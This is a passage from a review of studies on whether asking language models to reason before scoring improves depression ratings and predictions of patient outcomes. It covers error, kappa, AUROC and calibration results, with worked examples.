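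Teng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Depression Detection with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested a longer prompt on 56 interviews. The model first describes the person's emotions, then decides whether the person is depressed, then looks for causes, and finally gives a PHQ-8 score. The table shows the mean absolute error and the concordance correlation, which is 1 when the predicted scores equal the true ones and falls if they are scattered or consistently too high or low.

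| Model | Error without the staged prompt | Error with it | Concordance without | Concordance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 4.33 | 4.07 | 0.550 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 3.47 | 3.37 | 0.696 | 0.732 |
| o3-mini | 3.84 | 3.68 | 0.625 | 0.677 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.23 | 3.55 | 0.597 | 0.705 |

All four models improved, including the last two, which already reason by themselves. But GPT-4o's gain of 0.10 is less than 6 points in total across the 56 people, so a more accurate score for one person could account for it. Teng and colleagues ran no significance tests. The staged prompt also changed what the model had to look for, so the improvement may not come from the reasoning itself.

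*Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) is the best test of the instruction to reason first, though it uses Reddit posts instead of clinical interviews. Three models rated the severity of depression in 706 posts from each of two collections. One prompt asked only for the severity label, and the other asked the model to reason about the symptoms first. Chen turned off the models' built-in reasoning so that they would not reason before answering the first prompt. Agreement with the human labels is again measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

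| Collection | Model | Kappa, label only | Kappa, reasoning first | Severe posts missed, label only | Severe posts missed, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.288 | 0.340 | 29 of 56 | 34 of 56 |
| DepSeverity | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.219 | 0.504 | 16 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| DepSeverity | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.299 | 0.462 | 33 of 56 | 41 of 56 |
| DepSign | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.162 | 0.112 | 13 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
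| DepSign | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.109 | 0.228 | 9 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| DepSign | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.151 | 0.220 | 17 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

Reasoning first raised agreement with the human labels in five of the six comparisons, and the gains for the two larger models remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This seems to be because the models overrated severity less often. When asked only for a label, they rated 47% to 77% of posts above the human label. With reasoning first, the two larger models did so for only 18% to 24% of DepSeverity posts. The small Qwen model overrated severity no less often on DepSign, and its agreement fell.

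In every case where agreement improved, the lower ratings also meant that the models missed more of the severe posts. With DeepSeek on DepSeverity, kappa more than doubled, but missed severe posts rose from 16 to 42. A screening service would be worse off with that change, and could not tell this from kappa alone.

Part of the gain is also available without reasoning. Chen used 600 labelled posts to learn a fixed correction for each model's labels, such as reading every "severe" as "moderate". On DepSign this raised DeepSeek's label-only kappa from 0.109 to 0.246, slightly above the 0.228 it reached by reasoning without labelled posts. On DepSeverity the correction raised kappa only to 0.330, compared with 0.504 from reasoning. But the DepSeverity labels are doubtful. None of the posts come from depression communities, and when Chen relabelled a sample using clinical criteria, 13 of 25 posts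 labelled severe showed no signs of depression. So reasoning helped most on the labels that least resemble a clinician's judgement.

### Reasoning models on real depression interviews

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) uses real clinical interviews to compare reasoning models, which reason without being asked, with models that answer directly. The researchers collected 541 MADRS interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. One research assistant rated each interview, after reaching a kappa of at least 0.80 on every item in training. The researchers then tested 25 open models, from 0.6 billion to 400 billion parameters, 16 of them reasoning models. The prompt asks for the rating and then a short explanation, so the models that answer directly score before they explain. No model was told to reason first, so the study compares types of model and gives only indirect evidence about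 prompting.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses Qwen 3 Next, an 80-billion-parameter model with reasoning and non-reasoning versions. Kebe and colleagues removed the rated examples and the definition of the symptom and its severity levels from the prompt, first separately and then together. The table gives the average error per item, in points on the 0–6 scale.

| What the prompt contains | Reasoning version | Non-reasoning version |
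|---|---|---|
| Definitions and examples | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Definitions only | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Examples only | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.97 | 1.15 |

Without definitions or examples, the reasoning version was clearly better, but the two versions were equal when given both. Definitions and examples together cut the non-reasoning version's error by 0.27, more than the 0.18 reduction from reasoning without them. With definitions, the reasoning version gained almost nothing from examples. Reasoning seems to partly make up for a missing rubric, since the model can recall or work out roughly what the grades should mean. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the differences in most rows are tiny.

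Among the 25 models, the reasoning models had a higher average item error (0.99) than the others (0.87). This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning group includes several very small models, which did badly. Larger models had lower errors in both groups.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Kebe and colleagues also found that models tended to be less accurate for patients whose answers usually led to long reasoning. But when the models wrote more than usual about a given patient and item, they tended to be more accurate.

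Kebe and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps when a case calls for it, while long reasoning in general is a sign of difficulty. Suppose the models usually write 300 words when grading one man's sleep and 600 when grading another's. The second man's grade is likely to be further from the clinician's, presumably because his answers are harder to interpret. But if the models write 900 words about his sleep in a later interview, that grade is likely to be closer to the clinician's than his usually are.

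The figures fit that conclusion, but they do not show that asking a model to think for longer would make its ratings more accurate. For an increase of one standard deviation in log length, the regression coefficients are +0.225 between patients and −0.929 within them. The average item error of the reasoning models is only about 1 point, so an effect of −0.929 would remove nearly all of it, which is hard to believe. Nobody told the models to write more or less, so something else about those replies may explain the difference.

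### Ten small scores or one total?

The biggest improvement in the study came from item-then-sum scoring, in which the model grades each of the ten symptoms in a separate call and code adds up the grades, instead of a direct total, in which the model reads the whole interview and gives one number from 0 to 60. Kebe and colleagues treat an average error below 6 points as clinically acceptable.

| Model | Reasons by itself | Error, direct total | Error, item-then-sum |
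|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 5.53 | 3.80 |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 5.75 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 13.71 | 8.30 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | No | 8.88 | 4.30 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | Yes | 5.90 | 4.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | 21.09 | 4.03 |
| Qwen 3 30B | Yes | 50.22 | 3.98 |

For all 25 models, item-then-sum was more accurate than asking for the total directly. Between the two versions of Qwen 3 Next, reasoning cut the error on the direct total by 3 points but made no difference when the model graded one symptom at a time. When asked for a total, some reasoning models graded the items and added them up in their reasoning, but they were still less accurate than when each item had a separate call.

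Grading each item separately also lets errors cancel. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points per item, which would add up to 7.4 points over ten items if every error were in the same direction. Its error on the total was 3.80 points, so about half of the item error cancelled out.

Still, the table exaggerates the advantage of item-then-sum. Kebe and colleagues counted any reply without a usable score as the largest possible error, which is 6 points for an item but 60 for a total. A model that often runs out of room before giving a total therefore looks far less accurate than its actual ratings are. They report that QwQ 32B failed to give a total in 34.7 interviews on average, but that figure, like those for the other models, appears to be the sum of the failures on the ten items, so the number of failed totals is unknown. The figure for Qwen 3 30B is 175.7. If that were the number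 of failed totals, its remaining answers would have to be wrong by about 45 points on average, which is worse than answering 60 for every patient. More likely, about four in five of its replies contained no total.

The model also got different material under the two methods. To score a single item, it got only the relevant part of the transcript, a description of each grade and seven rated examples. To score the total, it got the whole transcript, a list of the ten symptoms and three examples. So even the more believable gains, such as the 1.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, may come from better instructions and shorter input as well as from splitting up the score.

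Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, compared summed symptom scores with direct totals on the PHQ-8, using the same transcripts and similar instructions. The advantage disappeared, and both methods separated people who screened positive from those who did not equally well (median AUROC 0.78). In 8 of 11 models, the summed scores were too high compared with the direct totals. Errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling, so a model that scores each of the eight symptoms half a point too high ends up with a total 4 points too high.

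The interviews probably matter too. A MADRS interviewer asks about all ten symptoms, so there is some evidence for each item. The interviews Lin used did not follow the questionnaire, and a model has to guess when it grades a symptom nobody mentioned. Telling the models to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent cut the median share of people they flagged by 27 percentage points.

Counting symptoms can also make severity ratings too low. Chen had models mark which of nine depression criteria each Reddit post showed, then turned the count into a severity label with a fixed rule. On DepSeverity, this rule missed 55 or 56 of the 56 severe posts. When the models went through the same criteria but chose the label themselves, they missed 40 to 44. A short post mentions few symptoms, however ill its writer is, so the count stays low. Criteria marking was more stable, however. When Chen ran the same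 prompts again, the two larger models changed 21 and 29 of 706 labels with criteria marking, compared with 105 and 132 with reasoning first.

*ADAPTS* (2026), a proposal for rating psychiatric interviews, favours splitting an interview by symptom because clinicians also judge symptoms one at a time. That may not suit every scale. In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested items from an autism assessment in which a rater judges a child's behaviour over a whole session. All the methods used the same reasoning model to grade one item at a time. Kappa was 0.30 when the model read the full transcript and 0.22 when it first extracted the evidence for each item and graded only that. With 40 children the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that extracting evidence can make the scoring worse when the judgement is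 about the whole conversation.

### A trained model that writes no reasoning

Fodor and colleagues got their most accurate ratings from RoBERTa, a small language model that outputs a grade without writing any text. They trained it on 1,100 MADRS interviews from clinical trials. On 251 other interviews, its average error on the total score was 2.96 points. Three general models, given the item prompt from the inpatient study without examples, had average errors of 4.04 (GPT-4.1), 4.08 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 4.13 (Llama 3.3 70B).

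The comparison somewhat favors RoBERTa, which was trained on ratings from the same team of reviewers whose scores served as the reference. GPT-4.1 ranked patients by severity better than RoBERTa on eight of the ten symptoms, but its grades were further from the reviewers' on all ten. Writing an explanation before the grade might help a model rank patients. But how a team assigns grades is a local habit, and the most direct way to learn it is from examples of the team's own ratings.

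Even the trained model, RoBERTa, was not accurate enough to check the clinicians. The researchers' classifier, which used reviewers' scores to find interviews that the original clinician had rated badly, reached 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With RoBERTa's scores instead, it reached 0.12.

### How big does a prompting effect have to be?

An improvement from reasoning first is only useful if it is larger than the changes that come from other, less deliberate choices. Lin's study gives a good idea of how large those changes are. It applied 880 raters to 189 interviews, where a rater is one of 11 open models combined with a particular wording, answer format, view of the transcript and way of calculating the score. None of the raters reasoned before scoring, so the study can't show whether reasoning helps. Each reply began with a fixed cue such as "Answer:", and Lin read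 off the probability of each possible answer. Two of the models normally write out their reasoning first. Lin left the reasoning empty for one, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and set the other, gpt-oss-20b, to low reasoning effort and read the score directly from its final answer.

Lin split the variation in the summed scores by source. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of it, while stable differences between the people interviewed, which a depression score should measure, accounted for 10.5%.

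The choices also affected who would screen positive. The table shows how many people got a different decision when Lin changed one choice and kept the rest the same. In the last column, both raters had to pick the same number of people, so they could differ only in which people they picked.

| Choice that changed | Different decision at a PHQ-8 score of 10 | Different decision when both pick equally many |
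|---|---|---|
| Another model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating instead of summed symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Undiscussed symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Meaning of the answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Digits instead of letters | 13% | 15% |
| "You are an experienced psychiatrist" in the prompt | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the answer letters, so that A means "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed one decision in five, although the reversal has no clinical meaning. If a reasoning instruction changes 10% of decisions, its effect is smaller than that of reversing the letters. Researchers should therefore test several wordings and more than one model before they attribute a change to the reasoning.

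It also matters whether the reasoning changes the level of the scores or the order of the patients. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of average over-rating led to about 13 more positive screens per 100 people. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked patients about equally well (AUROC 0.81 and 0.80). But out of 100 people, of whom 30 had a positive PHQ-8, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

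A clinic can correct scores that run too high or too low overall without any reasoning. Lin took 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores and reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of them. Among the other participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Using 80 participants instead of 40 made little difference. The new thresholds still missed many positive cases, with a median sensitivity of 56%. A rule designed to catch at least 80% of the known positives raised sensitivity to 78%, but accuracy was then 68%.

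Changing the threshold does not change the order in which a rater ranks people, which is why one person in five still got a different decision. To show a benefit here, reasoning first would have to improve the ranking. It would also have to do so by more than a simple alternative does. Among the summed scores, asking for digits instead of letters raised the median AUROC from 0.71 to 0.78. The PHQ-8 studies by Shi and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results cannot be compared with that improvement.

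Lin's models were small by current standards, with at most 21 billion parameters, and the larger ones ranked people better. Stronger models may depend less on such details. The study also compared the models' scores only with participants' own answers, not with a clinician's rating.

The corrections did not always carry over to new interviews either. Lin calculated each rater's average error on one set of interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores on a second set. The median share of people flagged fell to 23%, although 34% had a positive PHQ-8. Lin recommends treating any change of model or wording as a new instrument that needs checking again. A clinic that adds a reasoning instruction to a calibrated prompt would need to collect new labelled patients or at least re-score the old ones.

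## Does reasoning first help predict what will happen to a patient?

Asking a language model to reason first has rarely improved its predictions of later events such as death or readmission. Reasoning can change how many patients the model flags, but it has done little to improve how well the model ranks them by risk. Language models that haven't been trained on the outcome also tend to rank patients less well than a small statistical model trained on hospital records. Recent ones have narrowed that gap, mainly when they read clinical notes.

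### The answer is not in the record

For the woman awaiting a hernia repair, the HbA1c of 10.1% in her record determines her ASA class, but nothing in the record determines whether she will die in hospital. The evidence on that is mixed. Her poorly controlled diabetes makes infection more likely, but she can climb two flights of stairs, which suggests that her heart and lungs can cope with an anaesthetic.

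The base rate, or how common the outcome is among similar patients, also matters. Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, drew on 137,535 operations and procedures at three Seattle hospitals, and 0.3% of them ended in death in hospital. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence about one patient:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

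Here p is the patient's risk, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common her findings are among patients who die than among those who survive. If that ratio were 10, her risk would still be only about 3%. A chain of thought that lists three worrying findings and ends with "high risk" leaves out the base rate.

Both numbers have to come from data on many patients. A trained predictor, such as logistic regression or XGBoost, estimates them from past patients whose outcomes are known. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A language model can use only what it learned from text and any examples in the prompt.

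Researchers also have to make sure the record doesn't already contain the outcome. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict type 2 diabetes from earlier notes. One of their sources was MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. For about 44% of its diabetic patients, the date of the first diagnosis code did not match the first mention of the disease in the notes. Chaturvedi and colleagues removed the notes written after diagnosis because a model could otherwise have scored well by finding the diagnosis in the text, a task where reasoning first might help.

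### Eight predictions from surgical notes

Chung and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether reasoning first helps predict outcomes, though with a model from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo. The model read a description of the planned procedure and up to ten earlier clinical notes. It then predicted the ASA class, which is a clinician's judgement, and seven outcomes, each an event or a length of time after the operation.

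Half of the prompts asked for a step-by-step explanation and then the answer, and the other half asked for the answer and then an explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order. Chung and colleagues also varied whether the model saw the original notes or a summary, and whether the prompt included solved examples, up to 50 of them. Most of the tasks had about 1,000 test patients.

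| Target | Best result | Prompt that gave it | Effect of reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA class | F1 0.50 | Reasoning first, 20 or 50 examples | Better |
| Hospital admission | F1 0.64 | Reasoning first, 50 examples | Better |
| Intensive care admission | F1 0.81 | Reasoning first, 5 examples | No clear difference |
| Unplanned admission | F1 0.61 | Answer first, no examples | No help |
| Death in hospital | F1 0.86 | Answer first, 10 or 20 examples | Slightly worse |
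| Time in the recovery room | Average error 49 minutes | Answer first, no examples | Worse |
| Length of hospital stay | Average error 4.5 days | Reasoning first, no examples | Little difference |
| Length of intensive care stay | Average error 1.1 days | 50 examples, either order | Some help, but no better than guessing the mean |

Chung and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the answer depends on how ill the patient already is, because the notes describe that. They suspect that unplanned admissions come mostly from events during the operation, which the model cannot predict by reasoning about earlier notes. This explanation fits the results for ASA class and unplanned admission well, but not those for death in hospital, which surely depends on how ill the patient is. For that outcome, solved examples improved predictions but reasoning made them slightly worse. Perhaps the model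 could already identify the sickest patients without reasoning first, since it predicted death and intensive care admission well with every prompt.

The predictions of time were poor. For time in the recovery room, every prompt did worse than predicting the average for every patient. Without examples or reasoning, the predictions clustered on a few values and rarely went above 180 minutes. Adding examples and reasoning spread the predictions out more naturally but made them less accurate.

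### What balanced samples hide

Deaths, unplanned admissions and intensive care admissions each occurred in under 0.5% of cases, so Chung and colleagues built samples in which half the patients had the outcome. Such samples let researchers compare prompts on a few hundred cases, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the model would do in a hospital.

For predicting death, the prompt with 20 examples had a specificity of 0.81, and sensitivity was at least 0.93 with every prompt. At those rates, about 83% of flagged patients would die in a balanced sample, where half of all patients die. Among 100,000 ordinary surgical patients, 300 would die. The model would flag 279 of them along with nearly 19,000 survivors, so only about one flagged patient in 70 would die.

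*Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (Chen, Ruan and Chen, 2025) kept the natural rates in its 24,491 surgical records from a Taiwanese hospital, where 2.1% of patients died within 30 days. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 for death of 0.04, about what it would get by predicting that every patient would die. Adding passages from an anaesthesia textbook and solved examples to the prompt raised its F1 to 0.47, compared with 0.45 for XGBoost.

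The same additions raised the share of correct ASA classes from 42% to 84%. Since 62% of the patients were class 2, answering "2" every time would have beaten the model without them. Chen, Ruan and Chen did not test reasoning first, so their results don't show whether it would have closed any of the gap. But the gains from examples and reference text suggest that the model mostly lacked information.

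### Death after brain haemorrhage

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested how well a much newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, predicts which intensive care patients with a spontaneous brain haemorrhage will die in hospital. They used 18 facts recorded at admission, such as pupil size, other illnesses and the parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye, speech and movement responses. An XGBoost model was trained on these facts from 1,016 patients at three hospitals. In March 2026, they used the ChatGPT website to give GPT-5.3 Instant the same facts about 435 other patients, of whom 86 (19.7%) died.

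The "best threshold" in the table is the cut-off at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest.

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.581 | 0.951 | 0.16 |
| Direct prompt | 0.874 | 0.965 | 0.560 | 0.86 |
| Solved examples | 0.861 | 0.988 | 0.380 | 0.86 |
| Chain of thought | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.88 |
| Solved examples and chain of thought | 0.864 | 0.895 | 0.671 | 0.74 |

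Chain of thought did not improve the ranking of patients. Its AUROC was 0.006 below that of the direct prompt, and each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. XGBoost ranked patients better than all four prompts.

At a threshold of 0.5, though, chain of thought changed which patients were flagged. The direct prompt caught 83 of the 86 patients who died and chain of thought caught 77, but chain of thought gave about 30 fewer false alarms. This happened because chain of thought gave lower probabilities, and a hospital could have made the same trade-off by raising the direct prompt's threshold. When each prompt used its own best threshold, both had a sensitivity of 0.756, and specificity was 0.760 for the direct prompt and 0.749 for chain of thought. XGBoost had a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.83.

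For a perfectly calibrated model, the best threshold by this rule equals the share of patients who have the outcome, here about 0.2. XGBoost's threshold was close to that, and the language model's were about four times higher. Kuo and colleagues did no calibration analysis and warn against reading the thresholds as proof of miscalibration, but their other figures show that the probabilities were too high. With the direct prompt, about 54% of patients got a probability of at least 0.5. Even if all the others had got 0, the average would have been 27%, above the 19.7% who died. With chain of thought, the same calculation gives at least 23%. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so it does not detect probabilities that are too high. Nor does it detect risk polarization, a shift of the scores towards 0 or 1, if the order stays the same.

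Kuo and colleagues also asked the model to rank the 18 facts by importance, and compared its rankings with how much each fact contributed to XGBoost's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the direct prompt, 0.47 with solved examples, 0.35 with examples and chain of thought, and 0.32 with chain of thought alone. Only the 0.47 was statistically significant, and barely, so the differences between prompts mean little. The clearest disagreement was over the motor part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which ranked near the top for the language model and near the bottom for XGBoost, perhaps because the eye-opening score already provided much of the same information.

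This study has limitations that make it unwise to rely on it heavily. The prompt with solved examples used only patients who died, which may explain why it flagged so many survivors. Kuo and colleagues ran each prompt only once and sent all 435 patients in one batch. The model had to return the table with a single new column of probabilities, so it may not have written any reasoning about individual patients. It could have set out one general approach and applied it to every row, which is not quite the same as reasoning about each patient before scoring.

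### Heart attack risk, one question at a time

*Can Large Language Models Logically Predict Myocardial Infarction?* (Zhi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is another study sometimes cited as evidence that chain of thought lowers accuracy. It used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, for 316 people who later had a heart attack and 374 who did not. ChatGPT and GPT-4 read a first-person description of each person and rated their risk of a heart attack from 0 to 10.

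| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all the facts at once | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT, facts in three stages | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, all the facts at once | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, facts in three stages | 0.60 |
| Four trained predictors | 0.76 to 0.79 |

Zhi and colleagues, however, use "chain of thought" to mean a series of three questions. The first gave the person's basic details, symptoms and medical history and asked for a score. The second added habits such as smoking and asked the model to reassess, and the third added family history. In their example, a 59-year-old woman's score goes from 6 to 5 and back to 6.

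By the third question GPT-4 had the full description, yet it ranked people much less accurately than when it read everything at once. Its first score, based on part of the evidence, probably limited how far the later ones moved. If anything, this result supports giving the model all the evidence before asking for a score, but it does not test whether written reasoning helps.

### Untrained language models against trained predictors

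Whether a language model without task-specific training should estimate risk at all is a bigger question than whether it reasons before answering. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, the family of models that includes XGBoost, on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV. It reports AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better.

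| Model | AUROC, Vanderbilt | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Brier score, Vanderbilt | Brier score, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.894 | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 | 0.251 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.06 |

At Vanderbilt, GPT-4's Brier score was no better than the 0.25 that comes from giving every patient a 50% risk. GPT-3.5's low Brier score on MIMIC-IV is misleading because its ranking of patients was close to chance. The model probably gave almost everyone a low risk, which produces a low Brier score when the outcome is rare.

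The diabetes test by Chaturvedi and colleagues gave similar results. They matched the two groups on age, sex and race, so a model could not do well by relying on demographic differences in diabetes rates. On 291 MIMIC-IV patients, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.578 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.550. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained to output only "true" or "false" reached 0.644, and a trained model that represents each note as a network of events in time reached 0.675.

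Language models do better in comparisons with weaker predictors. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a 2025 scoping review, describes a study in which GPT-4 used 16 known prognostic factors to predict death in hospital among patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to get there. Its AUROC was 0.85, comparable to the established points scores. In another study, GPT-4 predicted which critically ill patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.82, about as good as specialists and better than the 0.66 of other doctors.

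*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable comparison. Language models not trained for the task predicted death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 0.898, compared with 0.880 for GatorTron, a medical language model fine-tuned for the task. Tests on discharge summaries gave even higher figures, such as 0.979 for death, but those summaries cover the whole stay, so the model was closer to reading the outcome than predicting it.

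On coded and numerical records, fully trained models still predicted better than language models. In predicting death in MIMIC-IV, the best trained model had an AUROC of 0.943. GPT-4o reached 0.860 with an improved prompt and solved examples, up from 0.762 without the examples. But with only ten training cases, the best trained model reached only 0.800, so a language model may be the better choice for a new or rare disease, or for a hospital with few past cases.

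### Same model and records, different outcomes

Some studies test the same model on several outcomes, with and without reasoning, which shows how much the effect of reasoning depends on the outcome being predicted. The earlier and more negative results come from *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four open models on length of stay, death and readmission in two versions of the MIMIC database. Adding a chain-of-thought instruction lowered F1 in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

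When told to reason first, Llama 3 70B's F1 fell to exactly 0 for both death and readmission, so it did not correctly flag a single patient. Either it said no every time or its replies contained no readable answer. Its direct answers on readmission had been little better, since their F1 of about 14% on the older database is what a model gets by flagging everyone. On readmission, the instruction may therefore have moved the model from flagging nearly everyone to flagging no one. F1 doesn't measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, so that may or may not have worsened too.

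Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, used newer models and measured ranking. Their direct prompt asked only for a probability, while their chain-of-thought prompt asked for at most three short reasoning steps first. Across six models and seven outcomes, chain-of-thought prompting brought no consistent gain. Solved examples helped more often, but no prompting method let a language model beat the trained predictors on any outcome.

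The next table shows the AUROC of three models on the same intensive care patients from the older database, MIMIC-III. None of the prompts told the model to reason, but DeepSeek-R1 does so by itself, unlike DeepSeek-V3.

| Outcome | Share of patients | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Acute kidney injury | 55.0% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
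| Sepsis | 46.9% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 29.1% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| More than one intensive care stay | 17.7% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 69.5% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

DeepSeek-R1's AUROC varied by 0.41 across outcomes, while the two DeepSeek models never differed by more than about 0.04. Both did best at predicting death, where the signs of severe illness are in the first day's measurements. They did worst on readmission, where they ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

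Wang and colleagues also report one of their largest gains from a reasoning instruction in predicting readmission. Chain of thought raised DeepSeek-R1's AUROC by 0.09, but only from 0.43 to about 0.52, which is close to chance. Logistic regression reached 0.73 on the same patients.

An AUROC below 0.5 is odd because the model would do better if its ranking were reversed. In *ClinicalBench*, all 15 language models in the main comparison also scored below 0.5 on readmission. One possible reason is that patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted. If they stayed in the sample, as seems likely in the data Wang and colleagues used, many of the sickest patients count as "not readmitted". A model that treats severe illness as a sign of readmission would rank these patients too high. Reasoning first would not fix this if the chain of thought only lists the reasons the patient is so ill. A trained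 predictor can learn the pattern from the outcomes.

Clinicians also found the reasoning about readmission less convincing than the reasoning about death. Five of them rated explanations that the best models in *ClinicRealm* wrote after reading discharge summaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings for accuracy and safety averaged 4.30 for death and 2.80 for readmission. The best model still ranked patients well by readmission risk on that task, with an AUROC of 0.876.

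## What does reasoning first do to the probability a model gives?

Reasoning before the score often pushes a model's probability towards 0 or 1, especially when researchers use the probability the model assigns to the answer word. But on factual questions, stated confidence is usually more accurate in models trained to reason than in ordinary models. The evidence on predicting patients' risks is more limited and less encouraging.

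### Calibration in 100 invented patients

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far probabilities are from observed frequencies. It sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, often ten bins of equal width. Within each bin it takes the gap between the average predicted risk and the share of patients who had the outcome. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of patients in the bin:

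$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b \right|$$

The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, needs no bins. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients die. With single-step prompting, a model gives 60 patients a risk of 0.1, and 6 of them die. It gives the other 40 a risk of 0.4, and 14 die. The first group's risk is correct. In the second group, 35% die instead of the predicted 40%, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The squared errors add up to 5.4 in the first group and 9.2 in the second, so the Brier score is 14.6 / 100 = 0.146.

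When the model reasons first, it gives every patient a risk of 0 or 1. Of the 70 patients given 0, 6 die, and of the 30 given 1, 14 die. The gaps are now 0.086 and 0.533, so the calibration error is 0.7 × 0.086 + 0.3 × 0.533 = 0.22. The model is wrong about 22 patients, each with a squared error of 1, so the Brier score is also 0.22.

| Predicted risks | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
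| Direct: 60 patients at 0.1, 40 at 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.146 | 0.69 |
| Reasoned: 70 patients at 0, 30 at 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Everyone at 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The reasoned scores are much worse as probabilities, but they rank the patients slightly better. The last row has a perfect calibration error but cannot distinguish between patients, because it gives them all the same risk. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which one training method gave a 30-billion-parameter model a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics problems. The model's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.508, about chance.

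A model can also have a low calibration error even when its scores are extreme. If it is 100% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time, its error is 0.05, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) therefore plot the distribution of scores beside the calibration error in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*.

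### Three ways to read a probability

To get an answer-token probability, the researcher asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, and looks at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The researcher then rescales the two to add up to 1, and the probability of "yes" is the predicted risk. This requires access to the model's output probabilities, which commercial reasoning models generally don't provide.

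Any model can state a probability, but models tend to reuse a few round numbers, and patients given the same number cannot be ranked against each other. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared stated probabilities with answer-token probabilities for 3,228 intensive care patients, with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b stated only 55 different risks, and seven of them covered 75% of the patients. Its answer-token probabilities took 1,375 different values.

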